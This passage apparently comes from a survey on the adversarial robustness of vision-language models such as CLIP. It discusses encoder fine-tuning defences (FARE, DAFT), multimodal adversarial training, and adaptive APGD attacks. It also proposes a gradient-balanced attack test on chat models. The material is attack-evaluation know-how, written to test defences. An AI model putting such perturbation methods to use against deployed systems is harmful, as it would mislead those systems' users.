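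For a model like CLIP, protecting each encoder also limits attacks that coordinate both inputs. If an image perturbation can turn the image embedding by at most 10° and a text change can turn the text embedding by at most 15°, the angle between them can change by at most 25°, however well the attacker coordinates the two changes. Fusion encoders and chat models process the two inputs together, so small shifts in both embeddings could have a much larger combined effect. LEAF's one-character changes also differ from the word substitutions in Co-Attack and its successors.

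Developers can instead attack both inputs during training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) cites 2024 work that extends adversarial fine-tuning to multi-modal inputs. It also cites methods that use adversarial training from the start of vision-language pretraining, which takes much more computation.

### Testing the defences with stronger attacks

Besides encoder fine-tuning, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) lists two kinds of defence for CLIP. These are prompt tuning and test-time defences, which act when the model is used and require no further training. A defence may look strong only because it was tested against a weak attack, so researchers use adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Adaptive attacks are especially important for testing test-time defences, as they are for image filters.

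The attacks on FARE and DAFT are adaptive in the basic sense that their gradients pass through the robust encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100 steps of APGD against several correct captions or answers in turn, then used higher numerical precision to attack the images on which this had failed. For question answering, they added targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues used a similar two-stage APGD attack, which changed only the image.

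Neither of these test procedures balances gradients across several questions about one image. In tests of multi-task defences against balanced attacks, adversarial training held up well against DGBA, but tuned task weights failed against WGD. Researchers could run the equivalent test on a chat model by optimising one perturbation against ten questions, once with the plain sum and once with balancing, and comparing the original encoder with FARE's. If chat models behave like Zhang and colleagues' networks, balancing will make less difference with FARE's encoder than with the original one.
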